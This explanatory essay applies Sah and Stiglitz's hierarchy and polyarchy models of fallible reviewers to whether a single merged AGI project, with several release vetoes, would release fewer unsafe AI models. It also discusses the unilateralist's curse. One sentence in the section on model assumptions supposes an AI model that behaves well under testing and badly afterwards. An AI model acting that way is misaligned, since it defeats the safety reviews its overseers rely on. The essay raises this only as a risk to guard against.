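# Hierarchy and Polyarchy Models of Organizational Error, and What They Imply for a Single AGI Project

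## How hierarchies and polyarchies make different mistakes

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed hierarchy and polyarchy models in a series of papers from 1984 onward to describe how individuals' mistakes add up inside an organization. In these models, fallible reviewers decide which projects go ahead. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer in the chain approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Hierarchies therefore let through fewer bad projects than polyarchies but turn away more good ones. Which structure is better depends on how much a bad project costs, how common bad projects are and how well the reviewers can spot them.

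Economists have mostly used the models to think about firms, committees and whole economies, but the same arithmetic applies to a question in AI governance. If the several companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can) merged into a single project, would the release of an unsafe AI model become less likely? The simplest version of the arithmetic, with two reviewers, shows why the answer isn't obvious.

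### Markets, planners and the assumption that nobody errs

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, a 1985 paper by Sah and Stiglitz, starts from the old argument between markets and central planning. The famous Lange-Lerner-Taylor theorem holds that a competitive capitalist economy and a decentralized socialist economy that uses prices are equivalent. Sah and Stiglitz objected that the theorem rests on models that leave out the most important differences between the two systems. In the standard models, a manager looks up the right technique in a book of blueprints. Nobody gathers the wrong information or draws the wrong conclusion from it, and gathering and interpreting information costs nothing.

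An organization's structure matters because people make mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the first version of their main paper, point out that a hierarchy and a polyarchy would select exactly the same projects if every reviewer passed all the good ones and none of the bad ones. In their example, another firm may take up a profitable idea for a new product after one firm turns it down, but if a single agency makes all such decisions and rejects the idea, nobody uses it. Unprofitable ideas get the same extra chances in a market, which is the drawback of the arrangement.

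Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, later added some real cases. Almost all the major office-equipment companies, with the exception of Xerox, failed to see an attractive market for copying machines when the technology became feasible. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's 1973 paper on pricing financial derivatives, now a classic, before one of them reversed its decision. Because that journal had already rejected the paper, this case fits the idea of a second, independent reviewer only loosely. These cases are also a biased sample, since people remember good ideas that were almost lost but seldom remember bad ones that found a backer on the third attempt. They illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it helps.

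*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) distinguishes two ways in which an organization's structure affects its performance. Structure can change the mistakes that individuals make, and it can change how those mistakes combine. The two-reviewer model isolates the second effect by holding individual mistakes fixed.

### Good projects, bad projects and the names of the errors

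In this literature, a project is anything that someone must approve or reject, such as an investment, a new product or a manuscript. Good projects bring an expected gain if they go ahead, and bad projects bring an expected loss. The reviewer who judges a project may be a person, an office or a whole firm. Reviewers can't tell for certain whether a project is good or bad, so they may approve a bad one (a wrongful approval) or reject a good one (a wrongful rejection).

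Papers use different names for these errors and disagree about which is Type I and which is Type II. Sah and Stiglitz, borrowing from statistics, treat "this project is good" as the hypothesis under test, so they call a wrongful rejection a Type I error and a wrongful approval a Type II error. Li and Hai (2026), who apply the model to panels of language models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use I for the cost of a false acceptance and II for the cost of a false rejection. Kretschmer and Jaspersen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Mediocrity*, call missing a good project an error of omission and backing a bad one an error of commission. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine judgment, uses "false negatives" and "false positives" for the same errors. "Wrongful approval" and "wrongful rejection" are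 easier to keep straight because they describe the errors.

A single reviewer approves a good project with probability p1 and a bad project with probability p2. Reviewers have some skill, so p1 is greater than p2, but they aren't perfect, so p1 is less than 1 and p2 is greater than 0. The reviewer can make the mistake of rejecting a good project, which happens with probability 1 − p1, or of approving a bad one, which happens with probability p2.

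Two more numbers describe the projects. The first, α, is the share of projects that come up for review that are good. The second, the harm ratio h, is the loss from accepting a bad project divided by the gain from accepting a good one. If a good project earns a million dollars and a bad one loses five million, h is 5. Sah and Stiglitz write the gain and the loss as separate quantities, but only their ratio affects which structure does better.

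### What two reviewers let through

The hierarchy can be modeled as a lower and an upper office. Every project goes first to the lower office, which either discards it or sends it to the upper office for a final decision. Each office has a veto, because a project needs approval from both. If each office approves a given kind of project with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, then both approve it with probability p × p, or p².

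The polyarchy consists of two firms. A project arrives at random at one of them. If that firm accepts the project, it goes ahead; if not, the project moves to the other firm, which can accept or refuse it in turn. No firm looks at the same project twice. The project therefore has probability p of succeeding at the first firm, and probability (1 − p) × p of failing there and succeeding at the second. The total is

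p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p).

Sah and Stiglitz compare hierarchies and polyarchies to electrical circuits. A hierarchy has its reviewers in series, like two switches that must both be closed to light a lamp, while a polyarchy has them in parallel, so closing either switch is enough. The order of the reviews doesn't affect the probabilities. Journals consider a manuscript one after another, while book publishers may consider it at the same time, but in this model that changes only the delay and the amount of reading, not the manuscript's chance of acceptance. Later work treats both structures as special cases of a committee rule, under which a project needs k approvals out of n. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes that the hierarchy is also customarily called "unanimity".

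Subtracting one acceptance probability from the other gives

p(2 − p) − p² = 2p(1 − p),

which is positive whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Since that is true of p1 and of p2, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones. This part of the result is very robust. It doesn't depend on how skilled the reviewers are, how many projects are good, or even where one draws the line between good and bad.

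Suppose p1 is 0.8, p2 is 0.3, and 900 of 1,000 candidates are good. These values are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic and not measured in any organization. The hierarchy then passes 0.8² = 64% of good projects and 0.3² = 9% of bad ones, which is 576 good projects and 9 bad ones. The polyarchy passes 0.8 × 1.2 = 96% of the good and 0.3 × 1.7 = 51% of the bad, which is 864 good projects and 51 bad ones.

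| Structure | Good projects approved (of 900) | Bad projects approved (of 100) | Bad projects as a share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 720 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Hierarchy of two | 576 | 9 | 1.5% |
| Polyarchy of two | 864 | 51 | 5.6% |

With no review, 10% of the projects that went ahead would be bad, so even the polyarchy filters to some extent. But it approves more than half of the bad candidates. The hierarchy approves only nine of them, but it also rejects 324 good ones, compared with the polyarchy's 36. Which record is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the table doesn't show.

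### When a second required approval pays

Count the gain from one good project as 1, so that a bad project costs h. The expected value per candidate is then

hierarchy: αp1² − (1 − α)h p2²

polyarchy: αp1(2 − p1) − (1 − α)h p2(2 − p2).

The two lines differ by 2p1(1 − p1) in the good projects and by 2p2(1 − p2) in the bad ones. Cancel the 2s, and the hierarchy does better exactly when

αp1(1 − p1) < (1 − α)h p2(1 − p2).

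On the left is the value of the good projects that the hierarchy loses, and on the right is the harm from the bad projects that it avoids (each divided by two). Solving for the harm ratio gives the break-even point:

h > [α / (1 − α)] × [p1(1 − p1) / p2(1 − p2)].

With the illustrative numbers, the threshold is 9 × 0.16 / 0.21, or about 6.9. The hierarchy does better when a bad project loses more than about 6.9 times what a good one brings in, and the polyarchy does better when it loses less than that.

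To see where this condition comes from, suppose both reviewers look at every project. A project with two approvals should go ahead and one with two refusals should stop; otherwise, as Sah and Stiglitz remark, there would be no reason to run the reviews. Hierarchy and polyarchy treat these projects the same way and differ only on projects where the reviewers disagree.

| Reviewers' verdicts | Good projects | Bad projects | Hierarchy | Polyarchy |
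|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 576 | 9 | Accept | Accept |
| Split | 288 | 42 | Refuse | Accept |
| Both refuse | 36 | 49 | Refuse | Refuse |

The two structures therefore differ only on the 330 projects in a thousand where the reviewers disagree, 288 of them good and 42 bad. Accepting these projects is worth 288 − 42h, which turns negative when h exceeds 288/42, the same 6.9 as before. Requiring a second approval helps only if projects on which the reviewers disagree should be refused; otherwise it can only do damage. Sah describes polyarchy as giving a project a second chance and hierarchy as making it clear a second hurdle.

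A hierarchy rejects every project that splits the reviewers, even though 288 of these 330 projects, or 87%, are good. People inside the organization may well see this as timidity, since one reviewer can block a project that is very likely fine. But it is the right policy when the harm ratio is 20, because the 42 bad projects would do 840 units of harm and the 288 good ones would bring only 288 units of benefit.

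Compared with a single reviewer, a hierarchy adds a second veto and so accepts 144 fewer good projects and 21 fewer bad ones, while a polyarchy gives rejected projects a second chance and so accepts 144 more good projects and 21 more bad ones. Because these differences are equal in size and opposite in direction, the break-even ratio is again 6.9, and the value of a single reviewer is always halfway between the hierarchy's and the polyarchy's. Leaving aside the cost of reviewing, a single reviewer is therefore never strictly the best of the three arrangements.

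Sometimes neither a hierarchy nor a polyarchy is the best choice. If the harm ratio is below about 0.7, it is better to approve everything without review, because the polyarchy loses more by rejecting 36 good projects than it gains by stopping 49 bad ones. If the ratio is above 64, the best policy with only these two reviewers is to approve nothing, because the nine bad projects that even the hierarchy approves outweigh its 576 good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) excludes this last case by assuming that some approval rule is worth having. That assumption is harmless for a factory or a film, but less obviously so for a decision that might end in catastrophe.

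### How the break-even point moves

The break-even harm ratio of 6.9 is quite sensitive to its inputs, above all to the share of good projects. With the same reviewers, the ratio would be about 75 if 99 in 100 candidates were good, and about 0.8 if only half were. A second veto is worth more where bad projects are common, because there are more of them for it to reject.

Better reviewers don't by themselves favor either structure, because the effect depends on which kind of mistake they make less often. Suppose they become much better at recognizing bad projects, so that p2 falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The break-even ratio rises from 6.9 to about 30. Bad projects now rarely get even one approval, so few of the projects that split the reviewers are bad, and a second veto mostly blocks good ones. If p2 instead stays at 0.3 and p1 rises to 0.98, the break-even ratio falls below 1, because the reviewers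 almost never reject good projects and an extra veto blocks few of them.

Sah and Stiglitz consider the case where the total value of the good projects equals the total harm of the bad ones. In the example this happens at a harm ratio of 9, since there are nine good candidates for each bad one. The two shares and the harm ratio then drop out of the condition, leaving only p1(1 − p1) to compare with p2(1 − p2). The difference between them factors into (p1 − p2)(1 − p1 − p2). Because p1 is greater than p2, the hierarchy does better when p1 + p2 is above 1, that is, when an individual reviewer is more likely to approve a bad project than to refuse a good one. A hierarchy therefore suits lenient reviewers, and a polyarchy suits harsh ones. The reviewers in the example are slightly lenient, approving a bad project with probability 0.3 and refusing a good one with probability 0.2, which is why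 the hierarchy already does better at a ratio of 9.

In 1984, Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favoring polyarchy were more plausible. They assumed that many ideas are unprofitable and that reviewers who know this become strict. Strict reviewers wrongly reject many good ideas, which a second firm can then accept. This is a reasonable guess about business ideas, but it applies poorly when reviewers approve most of what they see, as in the example, where a single reviewer approves three candidates in four.

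### What the model assumes

Each reviewer reports a single yes or no. A reviewer who is almost sure that a project is dangerous counts for as much as one with a vague doubt, and neither can pass on the reasons. Sah and Stiglitz use this deliberate exaggeration to represent a real limit on communication, which is that nobody can convey everything they have observed about a project or all the background beliefs with which they interpreted it. The assumption matters because if reviewers could pool their evidence, the organization could judge each disagreement on its merits and wouldn't need a fixed rule that always accepts or always refuses a project when reviewers disagree.

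The reviewers are also equally able, and their errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake on a project doesn't make another's mistake on it more likely. Multiplying p by p requires this independence. A footnote in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), the revised version of the main paper, states the assumption outright. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, notes that economic models with reviewers in series or in parallel assume independent errors, but Li and Hai measured language models' errors and found that they often occur on the same cases. If the second reviewer always repeated the first's verdict, there would be no split decisions, and hierarchy and polyarchy would both perform like a single reviewer who passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

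The model also assumes that p1 and p2 are fixed and the same in both structures. Real reviewers may relax when they know that someone else will check, or set a stricter cut-off when they know that nobody will. Sah and Stiglitz therefore advise treating calculations that change one number at a time "with caution". Their warning applies equally to the break-even figures above.

The model also assumes that both structures face the same projects, but people propose what they think will pass. A hierarchy with the same reviewers accepts any given project less often, so it would have to offer inventors a larger reward for each success to get the same effort, and the mix of good and bad projects might well change. The model also ignores how one project affects the value of another. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that such spillovers exist and may strengthen the case for hierarchy, because a firm that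 decides alone has no reason to consider the damage it does to others.

Assuming that projects come in just two kinds matters most when some losses are enormous. In their 1984 paper, Sah and Stiglitz also consider a continuous range of projects, with a chance of approval that falls steadily as a project gets worse. Under that assumption, a long tail of terrible projects improves the polyarchy's relative position. The two structures reach different decisions only when the reviewers disagree, and terrible projects are easy to recognize, so both reviewers refuse them and the structure makes little difference. The conclusion would fail if the worst projects were hard to tell from good ones, as with an AI model that behaves well under testing and badly afterwards.

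As Sah and Stiglitz put it in 1988, the members of the organization in their model have the same objectives and differ only in their judgments, so nobody approves a bad project for a bonus or blocks a good one to spite a colleague. Sah and Stiglitz knew that incentives matter, but left them out because other economists had studied them at length while neglecting honest error.

Finally, the comparison leaves out the work of reviewing. In the example, the hierarchy needs 1,750 reviews for a thousand candidates, because the upper office must review the 750 that the lower one approves. The polyarchy needs 1,250, because only the 250 refusals are reviewed again. The difference matters if reviews are slow or expensive, but it is small compared with a harm ratio of 50.

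Sah and Stiglitz argue that a hierarchy is equivalent to a polyarchy only if it makes a hard commitment never to intervene in its units' decisions. Without that commitment, a head office with the right to intervene also has an obligation to do so when circumstances call for it, and must keep gathering the information it needs. They therefore call it misleading at best to claim that a hierarchy must be at least as good because it can always decentralize, while independent firms can't simply turn themselves into a hierarchy. This seems right, and it means that one can't assume a merged organization will keep the advantages of independent units merely because its charter requires them to act independently.

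### Why the model bears on AI releases

Sah and Stiglitz expected their results to apply to firms, industries and governments as well as to whole economies. They did not write about AI, and no published work appears to apply their model to a merger of AGI developers, so this mapping is an inference from the structure of the two cases. The project is the release of an AI model, or its use inside the company that built it. The project is good if the model is safe enough to release and bad if it isn't. The reviewers are whoever can approve or reject the project, such as a safety team, a chief executive, a board or a government office. When one compares developers with each other, each developer counts as a single reviewer.

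Several competing developers resemble a polyarchy. If one of them decides that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to release, another with a similar model may decide otherwise, and one approval is enough for release. A single project that requires several approvals resembles a hierarchy. In the illustrative numbers, moving from two independent developers to one project with two vetoes cuts the share of unsafe models released from 51% to 9%, but raises the share of safe models held back from 4% to 36%. Many people would accept that, given how much harm an unsafe model could do. But a merger doesn't by itself create the second veto. If the merged organization has only one effective reviewer, it releases 30% of unsafe models.

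## The case for requiring many approvals in a single project

A merged developer with a single reviewer is safer than two competitors, but it isn't safe enough if one bad release could harm everyone. The case for a single project therefore depends on its ability to require several approvals for each release, with no competitor left to release a model that the project had refused.

Whether so much caution is justified depends mainly on the harm ratio. A company that backs a bad product mostly loses its own money, but an unsafe AI model could harm people who never used it, and grave enough damage would be impossible to repair. Rejecting a safe model usually just causes a delay, since the developer can test it further and release it later. Wrongful approvals may therefore do far more harm than wrongful rejections. Nobody has measured the harm ratio for AI releases, but a value of 1,000 can illustrate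 what follows if it is very high.

### How many approvals are best

In a hierarchy of n layers, a project needs n approvals, so it goes ahead with probability pⁿ. In the running example, each layer passes 80% of the safe models that reach it and 30% of the unsafe ones, so each layer multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 0.8/0.3, or 8/3. The odds start at nine to one, and releasing the approved models does more good than harm on average only if the final odds exceed the harm ratio. A harm ratio of 1,000 therefore requires at least five layers, since four raise the odds to only about 455 to one and five raise them to about 1,214 to one.

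The best number of layers is higher than the number that breaks even. Adding another layer to n existing ones pays as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it blocks:

(1 − α)h p2ⁿ(1 − p2) > αp1ⁿ(1 − p1).

With n = 1, this is the earlier condition for a second veto. Rearranged, it becomes

(p1/p2)ⁿ < [(1 − α)h / α] × [(1 − p2) / (1 − p1)].

The right-hand side is about 389. That is slightly more than (8/3)⁶, which is about 360, so a seventh layer is just worth adding. An eighth isn't, because (8/3)⁷ is about 959.

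Sah and Stiglitz reached their own formula in 1988 by treating n as a continuous quantity and finding where expected value peaks. If reviews cost nothing, it reads

n = ln(β ln p2 / ln p1) / ln(p1/p2), where β = (1 − α)h / α.

Here β is about 111 and the formula gives 6.5; seven does slightly better than six. The table shows the results for 1,000 candidates, 900 of them safe, when the gain from one safe model counts as 1 and the loss from one unsafe model as 1,000.

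| Required approvals | Safe models released (of 900) | Unsafe models released (of 100) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 30 | −29,280 |
| 2 | 576 | 9 | −8,424 |
| 3 | 461 | 2.7 | −2,239 |
| 4 | 369 | 0.81 | −441 |
| 5 | 295 | 0.24 | +52 |
| 6 | 236 | 0.07 | +163 |
| 7 | 189 | 0.02 | +167 |
| 8 | 151 | 0.007 | +144 |
| 10 | 97 | 0.0006 | +96 |

With only two reviewers, the best policy at any harm ratio above 64 was to approve nothing. With more reviewers, enough layers always make whatever passes them all safe enough to release, however high the ratio. The number of layers grows slowly, with only about 2.3 more for each tenfold increase in the harm ratio, so fourteen are best even at a ratio of a million. All this assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. Shared errors would undo much of the benefit of the extra layers.

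### Losses that fall on other people

A developer acting alone might choose far fewer than seven approvals without being careless. Suppose an unsafe model does 1,000 units of harm, but the company that releases it can lose only the 20 units it owns. The company does best for itself by requiring three approvals, but the world as a whole then loses 2,239 units for every thousand candidates.

Sah and Stiglitz remarked in 1985 that this kind of spillover "may strengthen the case for hierarchy." This supports a merger only indirectly, because a merger makes developers consider only the harm they do to one another. They still have no reason to consider harm to the public unless someone who answers to the public holds one of the vetoes.

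### What seven vetoes cost

Seven layers pass about 0.02% of unsafe models and 21% of safe ones, so the hierarchy refuses 711 of the 900 safe models. It is the best hierarchy in the table, but its net value of 167 is less than a fifth of the 900 that a perfect reviewer would achieve.

The hierarchy is also slow, because a released model has gone through seven reviews one after another. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if each review in a sequence delays the accepted projects, hierarchies lose the most from delay. Committees lose the least, because their members review at the same time. The seven layers carry out about 3,700 reviews for a thousand candidates. If each review costs 1% of what a safe model brings in, seven layers are still best, but at 2% the best number drops to six.

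Reviewers in such an organization may well feel that their judgment hardly matters. When one of the seven approves a safe model, at least one of the other six will reject it 74% of the time. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that this is one reason many people in seemingly important jobs feel powerless. More important decisions need more approvals, so each approval counts for less.

More accurate reviewers would let many more safe models through. If each reviewer approved only 5% of unsafe models instead of 30%, three layers would be best, and they would pass 51% of safe models. If each reviewer still approved 30% of unsafe models but approved 95% of safe ones, seven layers would still be best, but they would pass 70% of safe models. Better safety tests may therefore help more than another layer of approval.

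### The unilateralist's curse

When nobody needs anyone else's approval, the most optimistic party decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen conclude that the risks are too great, but the twentieth thinks the benefits are larger and goes ahead. This can happen even if all twenty want what is best for the world, and the more nations there are, the more likely it is that the most optimistic one has overestimated the benefits.

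In their model, each of N actors wants to undertake an initiative only if its true value V* is positive. Nobody can observe V*, so each actor relies on an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. When V* is negative, one actor wrongly judges it positive with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and the probability that at least one of the N actors does so is

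P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the initiative has a true value of −1, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. Whether the initiative goes ahead depends on the highest estimate, which tends to exceed the true value by more as the group grows, whereas the average of the estimates usually gets closer to the true value.

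This arrangement is a polyarchy. With p2 in place of p and N set to 2, the formula becomes p2(2 − p2), the chance that at least one of two independent firms accepts a bad project. In the running example, going from two developers to five raises the share of unsafe models released from 51% to 83%. The benefit is small, because two developers already release 96% of the safe models.

The resemblance isn't perfect, because in Bostrom and colleagues' model an actor's chance of error depends on how bad the initiative is. If the true value is −3 instead of −1, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead is less than 1%. The unilateralist's curse is strongest for initiatives that are only slightly bad compared with the spread of people's estimates. It would matter for catastrophic AI models only if developers' estimates of the danger were very far apart.

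Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that actors reach very different views about extreme disasters because such disasters are rare, which leaves people with little data and makes them rely on theoretical models.

### What would lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which an actor in such situations should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group no longer acts too often. They suggest three ways to follow it.

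The simplest approach is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This can fail when they don't know who the others are, when the information is itself dangerous, or when they still disagree after hearing everything.

Actors can also correct for the curse on their own, as bidders can at auctions. The winning bidder has probably made the highest estimate, so each bidder should bid less to allow for that. Likewise, an actor should ask what the initiative is worth assuming that everyone else has judged against it. For example, when true values and errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, two actors do best if each acts only on an estimate above 0.54, and four actors do best if each acts only on an estimate above 1.

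The last approach is to let the group or one of its members decide, with everyone complying but keeping their own opinion. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would work, though Bostrom and colleagues prefer existing institutions or a majority vote. They also describe a case from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until attendees at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

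A merger that leaves only one reviewer resembles the tallest-decides rule. In the running example, it would cut the share of unsafe models released from 83%, with five developers, to 30%. This removes the unilateralist's curse, but at a harm ratio of 1,000 it still leads to huge losses. Giving more reviewers a veto would reduce the share further.

Those vetoes are vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues apply their principle equally to groups in which any member can block an initiative, such as the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The most pessimistic member of such a group decides, so good initiatives fail too often. In their calculations for five actors, a majority vote comes close to the best possible result. The curse therefore justifies seven vetoes only if one also believes that an unsafe release does far more harm than a safe release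 does good.

### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks that institutions already deal with the problem in many fields. Suppose a computer screening shows a researcher that a malaria drug is promising but may have side effects. The researcher should still pass the drug on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch side effects. Drug development is already a long hierarchy, so its first reviewer can be lenient. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three.

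Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, argues that the benefits of acting against the consensus, as Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis did, far exceed the costs in most areas. Society already discourages dissent in many ways, from withheld funding to prison, so a principle of conformity would slow progress further.

Bostrom and colleagues had raised much the same objection to their own principle. They concede that following it throughout history might not have done more good than harm, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. But people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. And if past societies were too deferential for other reasons, the unilateralist's curse could have done good by offsetting that deference and still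 be dangerous now.

History is a poor guide here, because none of these people could have destroyed civilization by being wrong. Hornbein also allows that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution. The example of Stanislav Petrov, one of the heroes on Hornbein's list, supports the case for vetoes. Petrov was a Soviet officer and one layer in a hierarchy. In 1983 he judged a warning of American missiles to be false and refused to approve it as a report of an attack.

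### More developers, more draws from the urn

A comment on Davidson and Hadshar's forum post *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) makes a related argument. The post itself concluded, very tentatively, that centralizing development would probably do more harm than good. The commenter compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are AI systems that do what people intend, and others are misaligned and pursue goals nobody wanted. More developers means more draws, and so a greater chance of drawing a misaligned system. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) had already suggested that AGI is much more likely to end in existential disaster if more than a few well-resourced actors can build it.

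The commenter thinks a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one does good, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. Drawing an aligned system three months before someone else draws a misaligned one would not help much. The project should therefore draw as few systems as possible and inspect each one carefully. If it finds aligned systems, it should use them for safety research, which makes later draws safer.

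The commenter notes that the urn argument differs from the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises because people disagree about the same action, whereas each draw carries its own risk even if everyone agrees. If every draw has a 5% chance of being misaligned, five independent draws have a 23% chance of including at least one that is. In the hierarchy model's terms, the urn argument is about the number of candidates, and the curse is about the number of reviewers who can approve one. Because a single organization can train a great many systems, a merger reduces the number of draws only if the merged developer builds fewer systems than its predecessors would have.

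The argument depends on attackers having the advantage. One reply in the same discussion argued that a single responsible developer could change the situation for everyone, for example by finding a reliable method of alignment and sharing it. If so, each additional developer also adds a chance of a good outcome for everyone. The commenter thought this plausible but unlikely without centralization.

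### An international project with a monopoly

Vetoes inside one organization are of little use if an outside developer can release a similar model. Suppose a project with seven vetoes has one competitor, which has a single reviewer. The chance that at least one of them releases a given kind of unsafe model is 30%, compared with 0.02% for the project alone. The argument for many vetoes therefore depends on the project having something close to a monopoly.

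*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a project whose members would ban all training of frontier AI models outside it. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, joined by the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. A monopoly on this training would let the project slow down while AI was rapidly improving itself, and MacAskill thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

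The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block any deployment, as could any four founders together. To enforce these limits, the project would split its encrypted models among the founders and give the leaders of all founding countries access to kill switches in its data centers.

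This is one veto combined with a committee rule of six out of nine, which is much more permissive than seven vetoes. If each founder judged independently and as well as the reviewers in the running example, the founders would approve about 75% of safe models and 1.7% of unsafe ones. At a harm ratio of 1,000, that would still produce an average net loss. The company that built the model would presumably have reviewed it first, so the founders might not need to catch every unsafe model, but their votes alone would not be cautious enough.

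MacAskill's support for the idea is tentative. The note lists bureaucracy, less innovation and concentration of power among the possible drawbacks. A footnote to the newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* reports growing hesitation, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem to MacAskill more likely to solve alignment. That would weaken the case for requiring many approvals. If 99 in 100 candidates were safe instead of 90, the best number of approvals would fall from seven to four, though a merged project might not supply even four.

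### Lives and knowledge lost to refusals

One objection is that refusing a safe model can also kill people. If the model would have found a cure for a disease, patients die during the delay, and nobody can name them. A reviewer who blocks a useful model is much less likely to be blamed than a reviewer who approves a disastrous one, so an organization could easily give these deaths too little weight.

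The calculation counts them as part of the gain from a safe model. If a safe model saves a million lives and an unsafe one kills all eight billion people, the harm ratio is 8,000, and requiring nine approvals is best. If only one unsafe model in a hundred would kill everyone and the rest would do no harm, the ratio falls to 80. Requiring four approvals is then best, and 41% of safe models pass. So the objection can justify removing several vetoes, but removing all but one would be justified only if the ratio fell below about 6.9.

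Lost knowledge is harder to deal with, because the calculation treats each release as a separate event. Safe models could help researchers understand and improve later ones, which would raise the share of safe candidates and reduce the number of approvals needed. A project could get some of this benefit by studying a refused model under tight security, but it would miss what people learn from wide use. It could also let developers resubmit refused models, though this would give unsafe models another chance too. The value of a safe model should therefore include the research it makes possible, and a project that leaves this out will require too many approvals.

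## The case for several independent developers

The calculations for seven layers hold each reviewer's strictness fixed. Reviewers who know how their organization works would adjust their strictness to suit it, which can make independent firms look much better. Sah and Stiglitz found the conditions favoring polyarchy more plausible for this reason. Reviewers who know that most ideas are bad become strict, and a second firm can accept some of the good ideas they reject.

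Sah later conjectured that rejections do the most harm when ideas are unfamiliar. Even experts find such ideas hard to discuss because they have few past examples to compare them with. Reviewers may therefore reject some very good ones, and a long chain of vetoes could hold back innovation.

An organization's structure can also change which projects people propose. In the 1984 model, inventors get a fixed fee for every project and a bonus if someone accepts it. When p1 + p2 is below 1, a polyarchy attracts more good projects than a hierarchy if the fee is more than p1p2 / (1 − p1 − p2) times the bonus. For example, if reviewers approve half of the good projects (p1 = 0.5) and a tenth of the bad ones (p2 = 0.1), the fee has to exceed an eighth of the bonus. With a smaller fee, inventors depend more on acceptance, and the hierarchy attracts the better mix of projects.

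### How strict should a reviewer be?

In the version with adjustable strictness, a reviewer sees a project's true value x plus a random error, and approves the project if the total is above a cut-off R. The chance of approval is

p(x, R) = 1 − L(R − x),

where L(e) is the probability that the error is no greater than e. Raising R reduces wrongful approvals and increases wrongful rejections.

Suppose two firms can't tell which projects the other has already refused. Half of all projects come to a given firm first. The other half come to it only if its rival, which approves with probability p′, has turned them down. A project therefore reaches the firm with probability (2 − p′)/2, and the firm's expected profit is

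½ E[x p (2 − p′)],

where E is the average over all projects. The hierarchy's expected profit is E[x p p′], with p and p′ now standing for its two offices.

The factors 2 − p′ and p′ explain why the two structures call for different cut-offs. Bad projects have a low p′, so a firm in a polyarchy sees a large share of them, including many that its rival has refused, and nobody checks its approvals. An office in a hierarchy can worry less about bad projects, because the other office will probably stop them. In their 1985 revision, Sah and Stiglitz proved that firms in a polyarchy set the higher cut-off, as long as both structures' best cut-offs lie inside the possible range and the hierarchy's two offices use the same cut-off.

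They saw this caution in real companies, which often require an expected return above 20% but earn considerably less on average. Managers may set this requirement because they know that their most promising projects look good partly due to chance errors in evaluation, though they may have other reasons for demanding high returns.

Because firms in a polyarchy are stricter, it no longer follows that a polyarchy accepts more bad projects than a hierarchy.

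### When fewer than half of projects are good

Sah and Stiglitz completely solved one case, in which a good project is worth 1, a bad one is worth −1, and the error in estimating a project's worth is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2. Good projects then appear to be worth between −1 and 3, and bad ones between −3 and 1. A firm with a cut-off of 1 approves half of the good projects and none of the bad ones. With a cut-off of −1, it approves all the good projects and half of the bad ones. The reviewers in the running example, who approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, would have a cut-off of −0.2.

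The table shows what happens to 1,000 projects when each structure uses its own cut-offs.

| Good projects available | Hierarchy approves | Polyarchy approves | Hierarchy's net value | Polyarchy's net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 good, 0 bad | 225 good, 0 bad | 150 | 225 |
| 400 | 400 good, 150 bad | 300 good, 0 bad | 250 | 300 |
| 700 | 700 good, 75 bad | 700 good, 225 bad | 625 | 475 |

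When good projects are scarce, both firms use the strict cut-off. Neither approves anything bad, so every project the second firm adds is a good one. A hierarchy loses more good projects by being strict, because two strict offices would pass only a quarter of them. With 300 good projects, it does best by making one office strict and the other lenient, which leaves it with one useful reviewer. When good projects are common, both firms and both offices use the lenient cut-off, and the hierarchy's second veto removes more of the bad projects.

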